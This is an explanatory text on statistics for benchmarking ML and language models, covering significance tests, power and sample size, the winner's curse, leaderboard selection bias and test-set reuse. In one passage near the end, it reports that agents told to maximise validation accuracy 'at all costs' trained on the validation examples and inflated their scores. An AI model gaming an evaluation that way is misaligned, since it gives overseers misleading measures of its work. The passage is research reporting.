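The ranks of the new method's wins add up to 19, and its one loss has rank 2. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 64 equally likely patterns of signs. In six of them the smaller rank sum is 2 or less, so the p-value is 6/64, or 0.094. Five datasets give only 32 patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, and significance at the 5% level requires at least six datasets. Demšar's table for the sign test lists five wins out of five as significant, but the exact p-value is also 0.0625.

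Some researchers count only the datasets on which one method is significantly better. Demšar objects that if one algorithm beat another on all of 1,000 datasets, luck would be an implausible explanation, even if none of the individual differences were significant.

For three or more methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. It ranks the methods on each dataset, averages the ranks and tests whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, a follow-up test finds which methods differ. The Nemenyi test, which compares every pair, treats two methods as different if their average ranks differ by at least

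CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

where k is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets and q is a value from a table that grows with k.

In Demšar's example, four versions of a program that learns decision trees were ranked on 14 datasets, where a lower rank is better. The default version had an average rank of 3.14. Tuning one setting gave 2.00, tuning another gave 2.89, and tuning both gave 1.96. The Friedman test is significant, but the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between any pair, because the largest gap in average rank is 1.18 and the test requires 1.25. A researcher who planned only to compare the tuned versions with the default corrects for three comparisons instead of six. With Holm's correction, which applies the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value and relaxes it for each larger one, two of the tuned versions are significantly better than the default. Demšar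 advises against comparing every pair when the question is whether one new method improves on the others.

### Objections to the Friedman procedure

Critics argue that the Friedman test is unnecessary. Its null hypothesis is that all the methods perform equally well, which few researchers believe or care about, and corrections such as Holm's limit false positives without it. A defender can reply that the test is a quick first check, and Demšar found that it rarely conflicts with the follow-up tests. But as the decision tree example shows, it can detect a difference even when the Nemenyi test doesn't identify which methods differ.

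A worse problem with the Nemenyi test is that its result for two methods depends on which others are in the study. Suppose that method A beats method B on all ten of a study's datasets. With only these two methods, their average ranks differ by 1, which exceeds the critical difference of 0.62, so the result is significant. Adding three methods that are worse than both on every dataset leaves the ranks of A and B 1 apart but raises the critical difference to 1.93, so A is no longer significantly better. If the three extra methods always fall between A and B instead, the ranks differ by 4 and the result is significant again. A Wilcoxon test on A and B alone gives a p-value of 0.002 in all three cases. Running the Wilcoxon test on each planned pair, with Holm's correction, seems the better default because it keeps the other methods' scores out of the comparison.

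The most basic objection is that a p-value describes what would happen with another sample from the same population, and nobody has defined the population that benchmark datasets come from. This applies to both the Wilcoxon and Friedman tests. Boulesteix and colleagues propose that researchers first define an area of application, such as predicting disease from gene activity, and then, without looking at the results, choose datasets that represent it. The p-value then has a meaning within that area, if the datasets really are representative.

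Demšar's procedure also assumes that the researcher trains new models on each dataset. But researchers comparing language models usually train one model with each method and test it on every benchmark. If a lucky seed made the new method's model better in general, it would raise the scores on all 20 benchmarks, and a Wilcoxon test could give a tiny p-value even though the experiment had only one run of each method.

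## How large does the experiment have to be?

An experiment is large enough if it has the conventional 80% power to detect the smallest difference that matters. A team can calculate the necessary size before running the experiment if it can estimate how noisy the results will be.

### From standard errors to a number of questions

An observed gap is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Over repeated experiments, the observed gaps form a bell curve around the true gap, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So the experiment has 80% power when the true gap is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The standard error is √(V/n), where n is the number of questions and V is the variance of the difference between the models on a single question. The minimum detectable effect, δ, is therefore

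δ = (z_α + z_β) × √(V/n)

where z_α is 1.96 for the 5% significance level and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. Solving for n gives the sample size:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × V / δ²

For models A and B, V is 0.1396, so 1,000 questions can detect a gap of 3.3 points. Detecting a gap of 2 points takes 7.85 × 0.1396 / 0.02², or about 2,740 questions. If each model answered its own set of questions, V would be 0.4116, and detecting a 2-point gap would take about 8,080 questions per model.

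Because the formula squares δ, halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed, so detecting a 1-point gap between A and B would take about 11,000. Raising the power to 90% increases the number needed for a 2-point gap from 2,740 to about 3,670. If the questions come in groups, n must be multiplied by the design effect, so a design effect of 1.9 would raise the 2,740 to about 5,200. For a claim about training methods, n is the number of training runs instead of questions.

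The team has to guess V in advance. When answers are scored right or wrong, V is almost exactly the share of questions on which the models disagree. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* calculates that detecting a 2-point gap takes 4,904 questions if the models agree on 75% of them, but only 1,372 if they agree on 93%.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, suggest measuring the disagreement between models on validation data, the questions a team uses during development. Across 144 models from the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, they found a correlation of 0.99 between agreement rates on validation and test data. The validation results of 19 submissions implied at least 80% power to show an improvement over the previous best model, and 14 of them (74%) did improve significantly on the test data.

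The formula relies on a bell curve and becomes unreliable when there are few discordant questions. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark with 322 test items in many languages, reports its minimum detectable effect at a 1% significance level. Its top five fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of the items on average, and the formula gives a detectable gap of 3.6 points, more than the largest gap between any two (2.8 points). But 3.6% of 322 is only about 12 items, so a 3.6-point gap would mean that one system got all of them right and the other got all of them wrong. For a single language, with about 26 items and a disagreement rate of 25%, the formula gives a detectable gap of 34 points. Two systems that disagree on 25% of items cannot differ by more than 25 points, so no possible gap between them would give 80% power.

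### When models answer each question more than once

Miller extends the formula to experiments in which model A answers each question K_A times and model B answers it K_B times:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' probabilities of success. The answer noise terms, σ²_A and σ²_B, are the average variances of A's and B's answers to the same question. A team can estimate all three from earlier data in which the models answered each question several times.

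Miller's first example assumes no answer noise and an ω² of 1/9. Detecting a 3-point gap then takes 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. With the corrected variance of 1/12, the figure falls to 727. Answer noise has a larger effect. If each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, the noise adds 1/6 per model to the variance by Miller's own figures, and the example with the original ω² needs almost 3,900 questions. A thousand questions is therefore a reasonable minimum only when researchers can remove most of the answer noise or when the models agree on most questions, as A and B do.

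Miller's second example includes answer noise. With 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6.

### When there is no formula

Measures such as BLEU, which scores a whole set of translations at once, have no simple V. Card and colleagues recommend simulating the experiment instead:

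1. Choose the statistical test and the significance level.
2. Write a program that generates data like the data the experiment will produce, with an assumed true difference and realistic noise.
3. Choose a sample size and generate one dataset.
4. Run the test on it, and record the p-value and the direction of the observed difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times. The power is the share of datasets with a significant difference in the right direction.
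6. Change the sample size and start again from step 3 until the power is high enough.

In their example, a new model is 2 points better than an old one on a test of 500 questions, and the two agree on 90% of questions. Each simulated question therefore has a 6% chance that only the new model is right and a 4% chance that only the old one is. The simulated power is about 25% with 500 questions and nearly 80% with 2,000. For 500 questions, the formula gives 29%. The simulation's lower figure is about what the stricter, exact version of McNemar's test would give.

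Researchers can make the simulated data as complicated as the real data. For translation, Card and colleagues measured how much the BLEU gap between two systems changed when they swapped the systems' translations of a single sentence. They then drew simulated changes from a similar distribution and estimated that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a difference of 1 BLEU point.

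For human ratings, their program gave each rater a different strictness and each text a different quality. Without these differences, it would have overestimated the power. The most common design at a major 2019 language processing conference had three people rate each of 100 items. With typical variation between raters, that design was underpowered unless the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

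### What low power does to significant results

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Suppose A is truly 2 points better than B, and a test with 1,000 questions has about 40% power to detect that gap. An observed gap has to be at least 2.3 points to be significant, so every significant result in A's favour would overstate the true gap. On average, these results would show a lead of about 3.2 points, or 1.6 times the true one.

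Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this a type M (magnitude) error in *Beyond Power Calculations*. They measure it by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. A type S (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction. The table shows both errors for 1,000 questions and a disagreement rate of 14%.

| True gap | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results in the wrong direction |
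|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 7% | 5.6 | 12% |
| 1 point | 14% | 2.9 | 2% |
| 2 points | 39% | 1.6 | Almost none |
| 3 points | 72% | 1.2 | Almost none |
| 4 points | 93% | 1.0 | Almost none |

Gelman and Carlin found that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and sign errors when it is below about 10%. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12.

Their main example is a 2007 study of 2,972 Americans. It reported that 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios suggests that any real difference would be well under 1 percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a study of this size would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction and would overstate the difference eightfold on average.

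These calculations depend on the assumed true effect. Gelman and Carlin say that this assumption should come from outside the data, for example from earlier research, because small studies that look interesting usually overestimate the effect. They also warn against assuming the smallest effect that would matter, since the true effect may be smaller. This possibility is a good reason to distrust the size of a significant result, but not a reason to plan a larger experiment. A team that would not care about a gain of less than 2 points loses little by missing a gain of 1 point.

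The psychologist Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, doubts that researchers need these measures. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, Lakens and colleagues recommend reporting the critical effect size, the smallest observed difference that would be significant. For A and B, this is the 2.3 points above. It requires no guess about the true effect, and readers can see that any significant result would exaggerate a true 2-point gap. But it doesn't show how large the exaggeration is likely to be. In a reply to Lakens's post, Gelman said that ordinary power calculations can mislead researchers who ignore errors of sign and magnitude, and that researchers should do some analysis of the design before any study.

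### How often comparisons are too small

Card and colleagues applied their method to GLUE, a set of English language tasks that was then a standard test for language models. They estimated the smallest improvement over the best model of May 2020 that each test set could detect with 80% power. They then compared these estimates with the average gain in papers that had claimed a new state of the art.

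| Task | Test questions | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest tasks, the typical claimed gain was too small to detect reliably. The papers had compared their models with older and weaker ones, so later gains were likely to be even smaller. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test data. Card and colleagues estimated that about 51% of the claimed improvements would have been significant, and that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. The 46% figure may be too high because it relies on reported gains, which tend to be exaggerated.

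Comparing models that rarely fail takes even larger experiments. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight sets of prompts that test whether a model produces harmful answers. For comparing a model that does so 1% of the time with one that does so 0.5% of the time, the power of a one-sided test ranged from 15% with a set of 250 prompts to 59% with a set of 2,100. A two-sided, unpaired test would need about 4,670 prompts per model for 80% power. If the safer model failed only on prompts that the other one also failed, the formula for paired comparisons gives about 1,600. A set that is too small to compare two models can still be large enough to show that one model's failure rate is below some limit.

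Larger benchmarks have not solved the problem for models with similar scores. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculated how many questions it would take to detect each observed gap on two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Kotawala calls a pair of models unresolved if the benchmark has fewer questions than that. In a comparison of five small models on four tasks from the older version, 11 of 40 pairs were unresolved, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less and none of the 23 with a gap above 5 points. On the newer version, 4 of the 9 pairs of adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions.

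That number rose to 6 when Kotawala treated the test's 14 subjects as groups of related questions. The models ranked fourth and fifth differ by 6.6 points. Detecting that gap would take 432 independent questions, but the gap varies so much by subject that the estimate rose to 13,621. The higher count applies only if a new version of MMLU-Pro would draw new subjects.

An unresolved gap between two models can still be statistically significant. A pair is resolved only if its gap is at least 2.80 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. Kotawala's figures imply that the models ranked eighth and ninth, which count as unresolved, differ with a p-value of about 0.007.

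Kotawala also warns of a mistake in using power calculators designed for unpaired data. Suppose two models score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their answers. The paired formula gives 1,028 questions. A researcher might instead multiply the calculator's answer by 1 − 0.3 to allow for pairing. In Kotawala's comparison, Cohen's textbook formula, the program G\*Power and the R package pwr all returned 736, which this adjustment reduces to 515, about half the correct number. But 736 is the number of questions needed to compare one model with a fixed score. Two separate samples need about 1,470 questions each, which is what pwr's function for two groups returns when used as documented, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives almost the right answer. Putting the paired variance straight into the formula is safer.

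### Power calculated from the observed gap

After a non-significant result, researchers often calculate the power their experiment would have had if the true effect were equal to the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that this "observed power" depends only on the p-value and the significance level. For a two-sided z-test at the 5% level, a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%, 0.2 gives 25% and 0.5 gives 10%. Every non-significant result therefore has low observed power, so researchers can always use it to excuse the result by saying the experiment was underpowered.

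The 40% power of the comparison between A and B is useful for planning if the team chose a 2-point gap because a difference of that size would matter. If the team chose it because A happened to lead by 2 points, the power gives no information beyond the p-value of 0.09.

Sakai (2016), in *Statistical Significance, Power, and Sample Sizes*, reviewed 1,055 papers on information retrieval, the study of search engines. At least 862 made comparisons that seemed to call for a significance test, but only 133 reported enough detail for Sakai to calculate power. Sakai labelled experiments with an achieved power of 50% or less as underpowered, and those with 99% or more as overpowered. Because Sakai calculated power from the observed effects, "underpowered" means little more than "not significant", and "overpowered" means roughly that the p-value was below 0.00002. Neither label shows whether the experiment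 was the right size to detect the difference the researchers were looking for.

Some researchers instead calculate the minimum detectable effect after the experiment and treat it as an upper limit on the true effect. Hoenig and Heisey show that this fails too. Suppose two experiments each find a 2-point gap on 1,000 questions, but the models disagree on 14% of questions in the first and 30% in the second. The minimum detectable effects are 3.3 and 4.9 points, so by this method the first experiment seems to give stronger evidence that the models are equal. But its p-value is also lower (0.09 versus 0.25), which is stronger evidence that they differ.

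They recommend confidence intervals instead. The interval for A's lead includes 4 points, even though the experiment had 93% power to detect a lead that large. Showing that a difference is too small to matter takes a separate test with its own sample size.

Replication Index, a blog about statistics in psychology, argues that part of this criticism is unconvincing because many statistical quantities are transformations of each other. They are, and a transformation can be easier to read than the original. The harm comes from presenting observed power as additional evidence about a result whose p-value the reader already knows.

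Kotawala's main measure, the resolution ratio, faces the same criticism. It is the number of questions in the benchmark divided by the number needed to detect the observed gap, and it equals the square of the gap in standard errors, divided by 7.85. For A and B, it is 1,000 / 2,740, or 0.36. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair the ratio contains no information beyond the p-value, and uses it only to describe the size of the benchmark. This avoids the fallacy, and "you would need 2.7 times as many questions" is easier to act on than "p = 0.09". But the ratio depends on the observed gap, which is uncertain. If A's true lead were 4.3 points, the top of the confidence interval, about 590 questions would be enough, but if A had no true lead, no number of questions would be enough. A leaderboard could instead publish the smallest gap it can detect at typical disagreement rates, which doesn't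 depend on the observed gap.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a team collects a fixed total number of answers from each model, with K answers per question. The variance of the estimated gap is (Kω² + σ²_A + σ²_B) divided by that total, so it is lowest when each question is asked only once, as it is for a single score. In Miller's second example, asking 1,980 questions once each instead of 198 questions ten times would lower the detectable gap from 7.5 to 4.2 points.

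New questions may cost far more than new answers, however. If writing a question costs c times as much as collecting one answer to it from each model, the best number of answers per question is

K = √(c × (σ²_A + σ²_B) / ω²)

With Miller's variances and questions that cost 12 times as much as answers, this gives 6.

Collecting several answers per question is also the main option when a team has used every question in a benchmark. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, the gap was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging the results of five consecutive checkpoints from each run raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

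Messing found that differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance in a model's score on MMLU. Messing therefore plans a fixed number of model calls by using all the available questions first, then adding new wordings of the prompt instead of repeating the same one.

A team can also choose which questions to repeat. In a 2025 paper, *Position*, Jo and Wilson recommend asking every question a few times, then dividing the remaining answers among the questions in proportion to the standard deviation of each question's answers. A question that the model gets right half the time would receive five extra answers for every three given to one that it gets right 90% of the time. This makes only the score on the questions in the test more precise.

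Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, also estimate the score on a fixed set of runs. They planned five runs of each of 880 coding tasks but paid for only 1,100 of the 4,400, one for every task and a second for 220 tasks chosen at random. If the repeated runs rarely disagree with the first ones, the missing runs probably would not change the score much, so the confidence interval can be narrower. For 15 of 16 model configurations, it was narrower on average than with runs chosen completely at random, with a median reduction of 31%. The interval does not cover performance on other coding tasks.

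Less noisy measures reduce V without more questions. A score from 0 to 1 often contains more information than a verdict of right or wrong. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) uses such scores to choose the next question for each model and stops when the ranking is statistically clear. Stopping this way took 32% fewer questions than asking a fixed number. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) collects extra model outputs that correlate with whether the answers are correct. Researchers can learn the average of this signal precisely by sampling it many times. If the signal was unusually high in the run they scored, the score is probably a little too high, and they can correct it.

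The last option is to test a hypothesis that predicts a larger effect. Detecting a 5-point gap between A and B takes about 430 questions, less than a sixth of the number for 2 points. The team that trains on misspelled text could use much more of it, or test on much worse spelling, so that any real benefit would be larger. Assuming a larger effect without changing the experiment raises the calculated power but not the actual power, and Gelman and Carlin suspect that researchers who have to report a power analysis often do this. For benchmarks that can no longer detect typical improvements, such as MRPC and SST-2, Card and colleagues recommend adding questions or retiring the benchmark.

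## What goes wrong when comparisons are chosen after seeing the results?

Two short calculations show how much it matters when a team tries many things and publishes only the ones that worked.

Suppose a team tests 20 changes to a model and none of them has any effect. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly giving a non-significant result. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the team has a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

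Suppose a team has ten equally good variants of a model and measures each one's score with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the centre, so the top-scoring variant looks about 1.5 points better than it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The average bias is 0.6 points for the better of two variants, 2.5 for the best of 100 and 3.2 for the best of 1,000.

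The bias is smaller when the variants answer the same questions, because their chance errors are correlated. Suppose model A was the best of ten variants of a new design, and any two of the eleven models (the ten variants and B) disagree on 14% of the 1,000 questions. If all eleven are equally accurate, A still leads B by 1.3 points on average, and by 2 points or more 23% of the time. An ordinary test finds A significantly better than B in 14% of cases, compared with 2.5% for a single variant.

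Picking the best variant is still worthwhile if the variants really differ. If their true scores and the measurement errors both have a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring of ten variants scores about 2.2 points above the average variant. On average, half of that lead is real, but the score alone doesn't show how much is real in a particular case.

### Where the choices hide

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 practices that can inflate a result without amounting to fraud. Many consist of trying several versions of an experiment and reporting the best one.

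| What the researcher picks after seeing scores | Example |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Training with many seeds and reporting the best run |
| Prompt | Trying many wordings, which can add about 10 points on hard tasks |
| Testing software | One Llama model scored about 30% lower on MMLU with one program than with two others |
| Metric | Switching to the scoring rule that favours the new model |
| Benchmarks | Leaving out a benchmark, or part of one, on which the new model loses |
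| Baseline | Comparing with an old or poorly tuned rival |

Researchers can also choose a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, after seeing the results. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) point out in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that the developers of the language model RoBERTa kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy and then reported its accuracy on the same data.

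The choice of a weak baseline can matter more than any of the other choices. Leech and colleagues cite a finding that, among papers in which machine learning beat conventional methods for solving differential equations, 79% had compared it with a weak version of those methods.

Researchers can do most of these things without meaning to mislead anyone. Someone who rewrites a prompt until the model follows the instructions has made several comparisons, but may not remember how many. Leech and colleagues aimed to show that the practices exist, and do not estimate how common they are.

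### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena scores models by having people vote between pairs of anonymous answers. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on two million of these contests and found that some companies had tested several unreleased variants on the site and published a score only for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

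Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for its size. In one place, testing 10 variants adds about 100 points to the best score, and in another, testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation took the highest of several draws from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The objection is sound because the gain is proportional to that width.

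LMArena estimated the bias at about 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which is roughly what the winner's curse would produce. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest score among 50 identical models is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that picks its highest-scoring variant benefits from this noise. The intervals extend about 20 points either way, so the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would, on average, score about 20 points too high.

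*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that defends the Arena, argues that the simulation confuses this noise with real differences between variants, and that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The distinction is fair, but a company that can enter only one variant misses both the gain from finding a better variant and the gain from luck. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models with several private variants overtook a stronger family with a single entry.

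LMArena says any company may test as many variants as the site has capacity for. In an earlier reply, its operators stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Willison criticised that reply for skipping the selection problem. The rule doesn't remove the bias if the company released the model because of its score.

Votes cast after a model's release reduce this bias. If the first 3,000 votes overstate a model's score by 11 points, another 3,000 fresh votes lower the bias in the combined score to between 5 and 6 points. If a developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish the score of every variant and to cap the number that each company can test.

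### Correcting for the number of tests

If a team reports all its comparisons, it can correct the p-values for their number. Suppose the team compares a new method with a baseline on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
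| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Significant results | 5 without correction | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With six tests, Holm's correction divides it by six for the smallest p-value, by five for the next and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets each one's threshold at 5% times its rank, divided by six. It finds the largest p-value within its threshold and counts that one and every smaller one as significant.

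The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the family-wise error rate (the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests) to 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Holm's correction gives every significant result that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more, so it is the better choice for a list of p-values.

Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the share of significant results that are false positives, to 5% on average if the tests are independent or positively correlated. It suits a team screening 200 settings to decide which to study further, since a few false leads do little harm. Holm's correction is safer for a paper's main claim, because readers may remember only the one result that turns out to be false.

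The team also has to decide which tests to correct together as a family. A good rule is to include every test that could have supported the claim if it had come out significant. For the claim that the method helps on at least one of six benchmarks, the family has six tests, or 120 if the team tried 20 variants on each benchmark, including any left out of the paper. If the team named one benchmark as decisive before the experiment, that test needs no correction. The claim that the method is better on all six also needs no correction, because every test has to be significant.

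Corrections for multiple comparisons have two weaknesses. They change the p-values but not the scores, so the winning variant's lead is still exaggerated. They also depend on the number of comparisons, which a researcher can't determine if they looked at the data before deciding which single test to run. Choosing the analysis before seeing the data avoids this second problem.

### Reusing a test set

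When researchers use the same test set for years, earlier scores influence the design of each new model. This can bias results much more than picking the best model from a fixed list.

Suppose someone submits 700 sets of random answers to a test with 1,000 yes/no questions and learns the score of each. The best set will score about 55%. The person can do better by keeping the 350 or so sets that scored above 50% and answering each question by majority vote among them. The combined answers will score about 68% on this test, but would score about 50% on new questions.

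Honest analysis can produce the same effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated data with 10,000 variables, none of them related to the label to be predicted. They chose variables that correlated strongly with the label in both the training data and a separate holdout set, and built a classifier from 500 of them. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data.

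Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which researchers can access only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each model, Thresholdout compares the score on the training data with the score on the holdout set. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more scores. Thresholdout prevented overfitting in the experiment, but the threshold was 4 points and the returned scores could be off by that much, which is too imprecise to detect the 1- or 2-point gaps between many models.

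In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder, a simpler rule for leaderboards that publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best one so far. The random-answer trick fails under this rule because almost none of the 700 submissions beats the previous best, so the person learns almost nothing. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that the Ladder works because a competition only has to track the best model, whereas keeping every score accurate is provably hard once there are too many adaptive submissions.

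*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) calculates a guarantee for a version of the Ladder that tells researchers only whether a submission beat the previous best. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers. After a Bonferroni correction over all of them, the final model's true accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of its measured accuracy, with 95% confidence, when there are 5,000 validation examples. In the paper's experiments, the actual gap never exceeded 1.9 points.

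Real benchmarks have also stayed more reliable under reuse than the theory guarantees. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet. If overfitting to the old test sets had caused the fall, recent models should have gained less on the new sets than on the old ones, but they gained more. Recht and colleagues attribute the fall to slightly harder images.

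Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 competitions on Kaggle. Contestants there see their score on one part of the test set during the competition, and the organisers use a second part only to pick the winner. The two scores were usually close, and even among the best submissions they typically differed by less than 1 point of accuracy. The main exceptions were competitions where the first part had only 90 examples, the data came from only seven people, or the two parts differed systematically.

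Tuning on the test set changes rankings more when only some of the models are tuned that way. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to compare tuning on the test set with tuning on separate validation data. Tuning on the test set raised the reported accuracy of 40 combinations of model and dataset by 0.1 to 2.8 points. When every model was tuned this way, only two of the 40 overtook a rival, and the top model never changed. When one model was tuned this way and its rivals were not, 18 of the 40 overtook at least one rival. A published score that came from tuning on the test set is therefore an unfair target for a team that tuned on separate validation data.

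Old benchmarks are harder to trust for language models, because these models train on web text that may include the test questions, and some will have seen more of the questions than others. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, adds that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the strongest ones.

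### When programs search for prompts and models

Software can now write and test hundreds of prompts or training programs without a researcher. Bertran and colleagues let Claude-based agents improve models on eight datasets, with up to several hundred attempts each. The agents saw only their scores on 5,000 or more validation examples, and those scores stayed close to their scores on data they never saw.

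The researchers think this is because good training recipes are simple. They had another model summarise each recipe in at most 32 tokens and gave the summary to a fresh agent, which had the training data but not the validation data. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent's model came within 5% of the original's performance or beat it. A summary that short can hold little information about quirks of the validation set.

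The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". Some trained directly on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. An evaluator can prevent this by withholding the examples and returning only scores.

Searching for prompts still produces a winner's curse. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two automatic methods to search for prompts for 11 language models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. They then tested the shortlist from each search on a separate set of questions. The best prompt's score on those questions averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

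Most of that gap is probably not bias. The reference assumes a random pick from the shortlist in which a prompt that is 10 points more accurate gets only about 10% more weight. It is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and the best prompt may really be better than that. A fairer comparison is to pick the best prompt on half of the questions and score it on the other half, averaging over ten random splits. The winner's score on all the questions was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the average from these splits. This difference slightly overstates the bias, because half the questions are a less reliable guide to the best prompt than the full set.

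Zhang and colleagues propose SIREN, which freezes the shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a fresh set of questions in two. One half determines the weight of each prompt, and the other measures the weighted average of their scores. SIREN's confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both steps. Its estimates were within 0.2 points of the reference on average, though the reference uses SIREN's own way of choosing prompts. SIREN's guarantees hold only if the prompt search is finished and never used the evaluation questions. SIREN estimates how well a weighted random choice from the shortlist would do, so a team that will deploy its single best prompt should instead use repeated splits that pick one winner each time.

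### A fresh test set

The simplest remedy is to choose the best variant on one set of questions, then test it once on new ones. The winner's luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so its new score is unbiased no matter how many variants the team tried. Because the team runs only one test on the new questions, the p-value needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

If A was the best of ten variants on the original 1,000 questions, the team needs about 2,740 new questions for 80% power to confirm a true 2-point lead over B. The team could instead compare all ten variants with B on the same questions and apply a Bonferroni correction. That takes about 4,650 questions and 51,000 answers from the eleven models, while the two-stage plan of picking the best variant and then retesting it against B takes 3,740 questions and 16,500 answers. However, the first stage can pick the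 wrong variant. If only one of the ten is better than B, by 2 points, it has about a 78% chance of scoring highest on 1,000 questions.

A team that cannot get new questions can use 500 of its 1,000 to choose the variant and the other 500 to test it, but this raises the smallest gap it can reliably detect from 3.3 to 4.7 points. If the claim is about a training method, the final test also needs new training runs.

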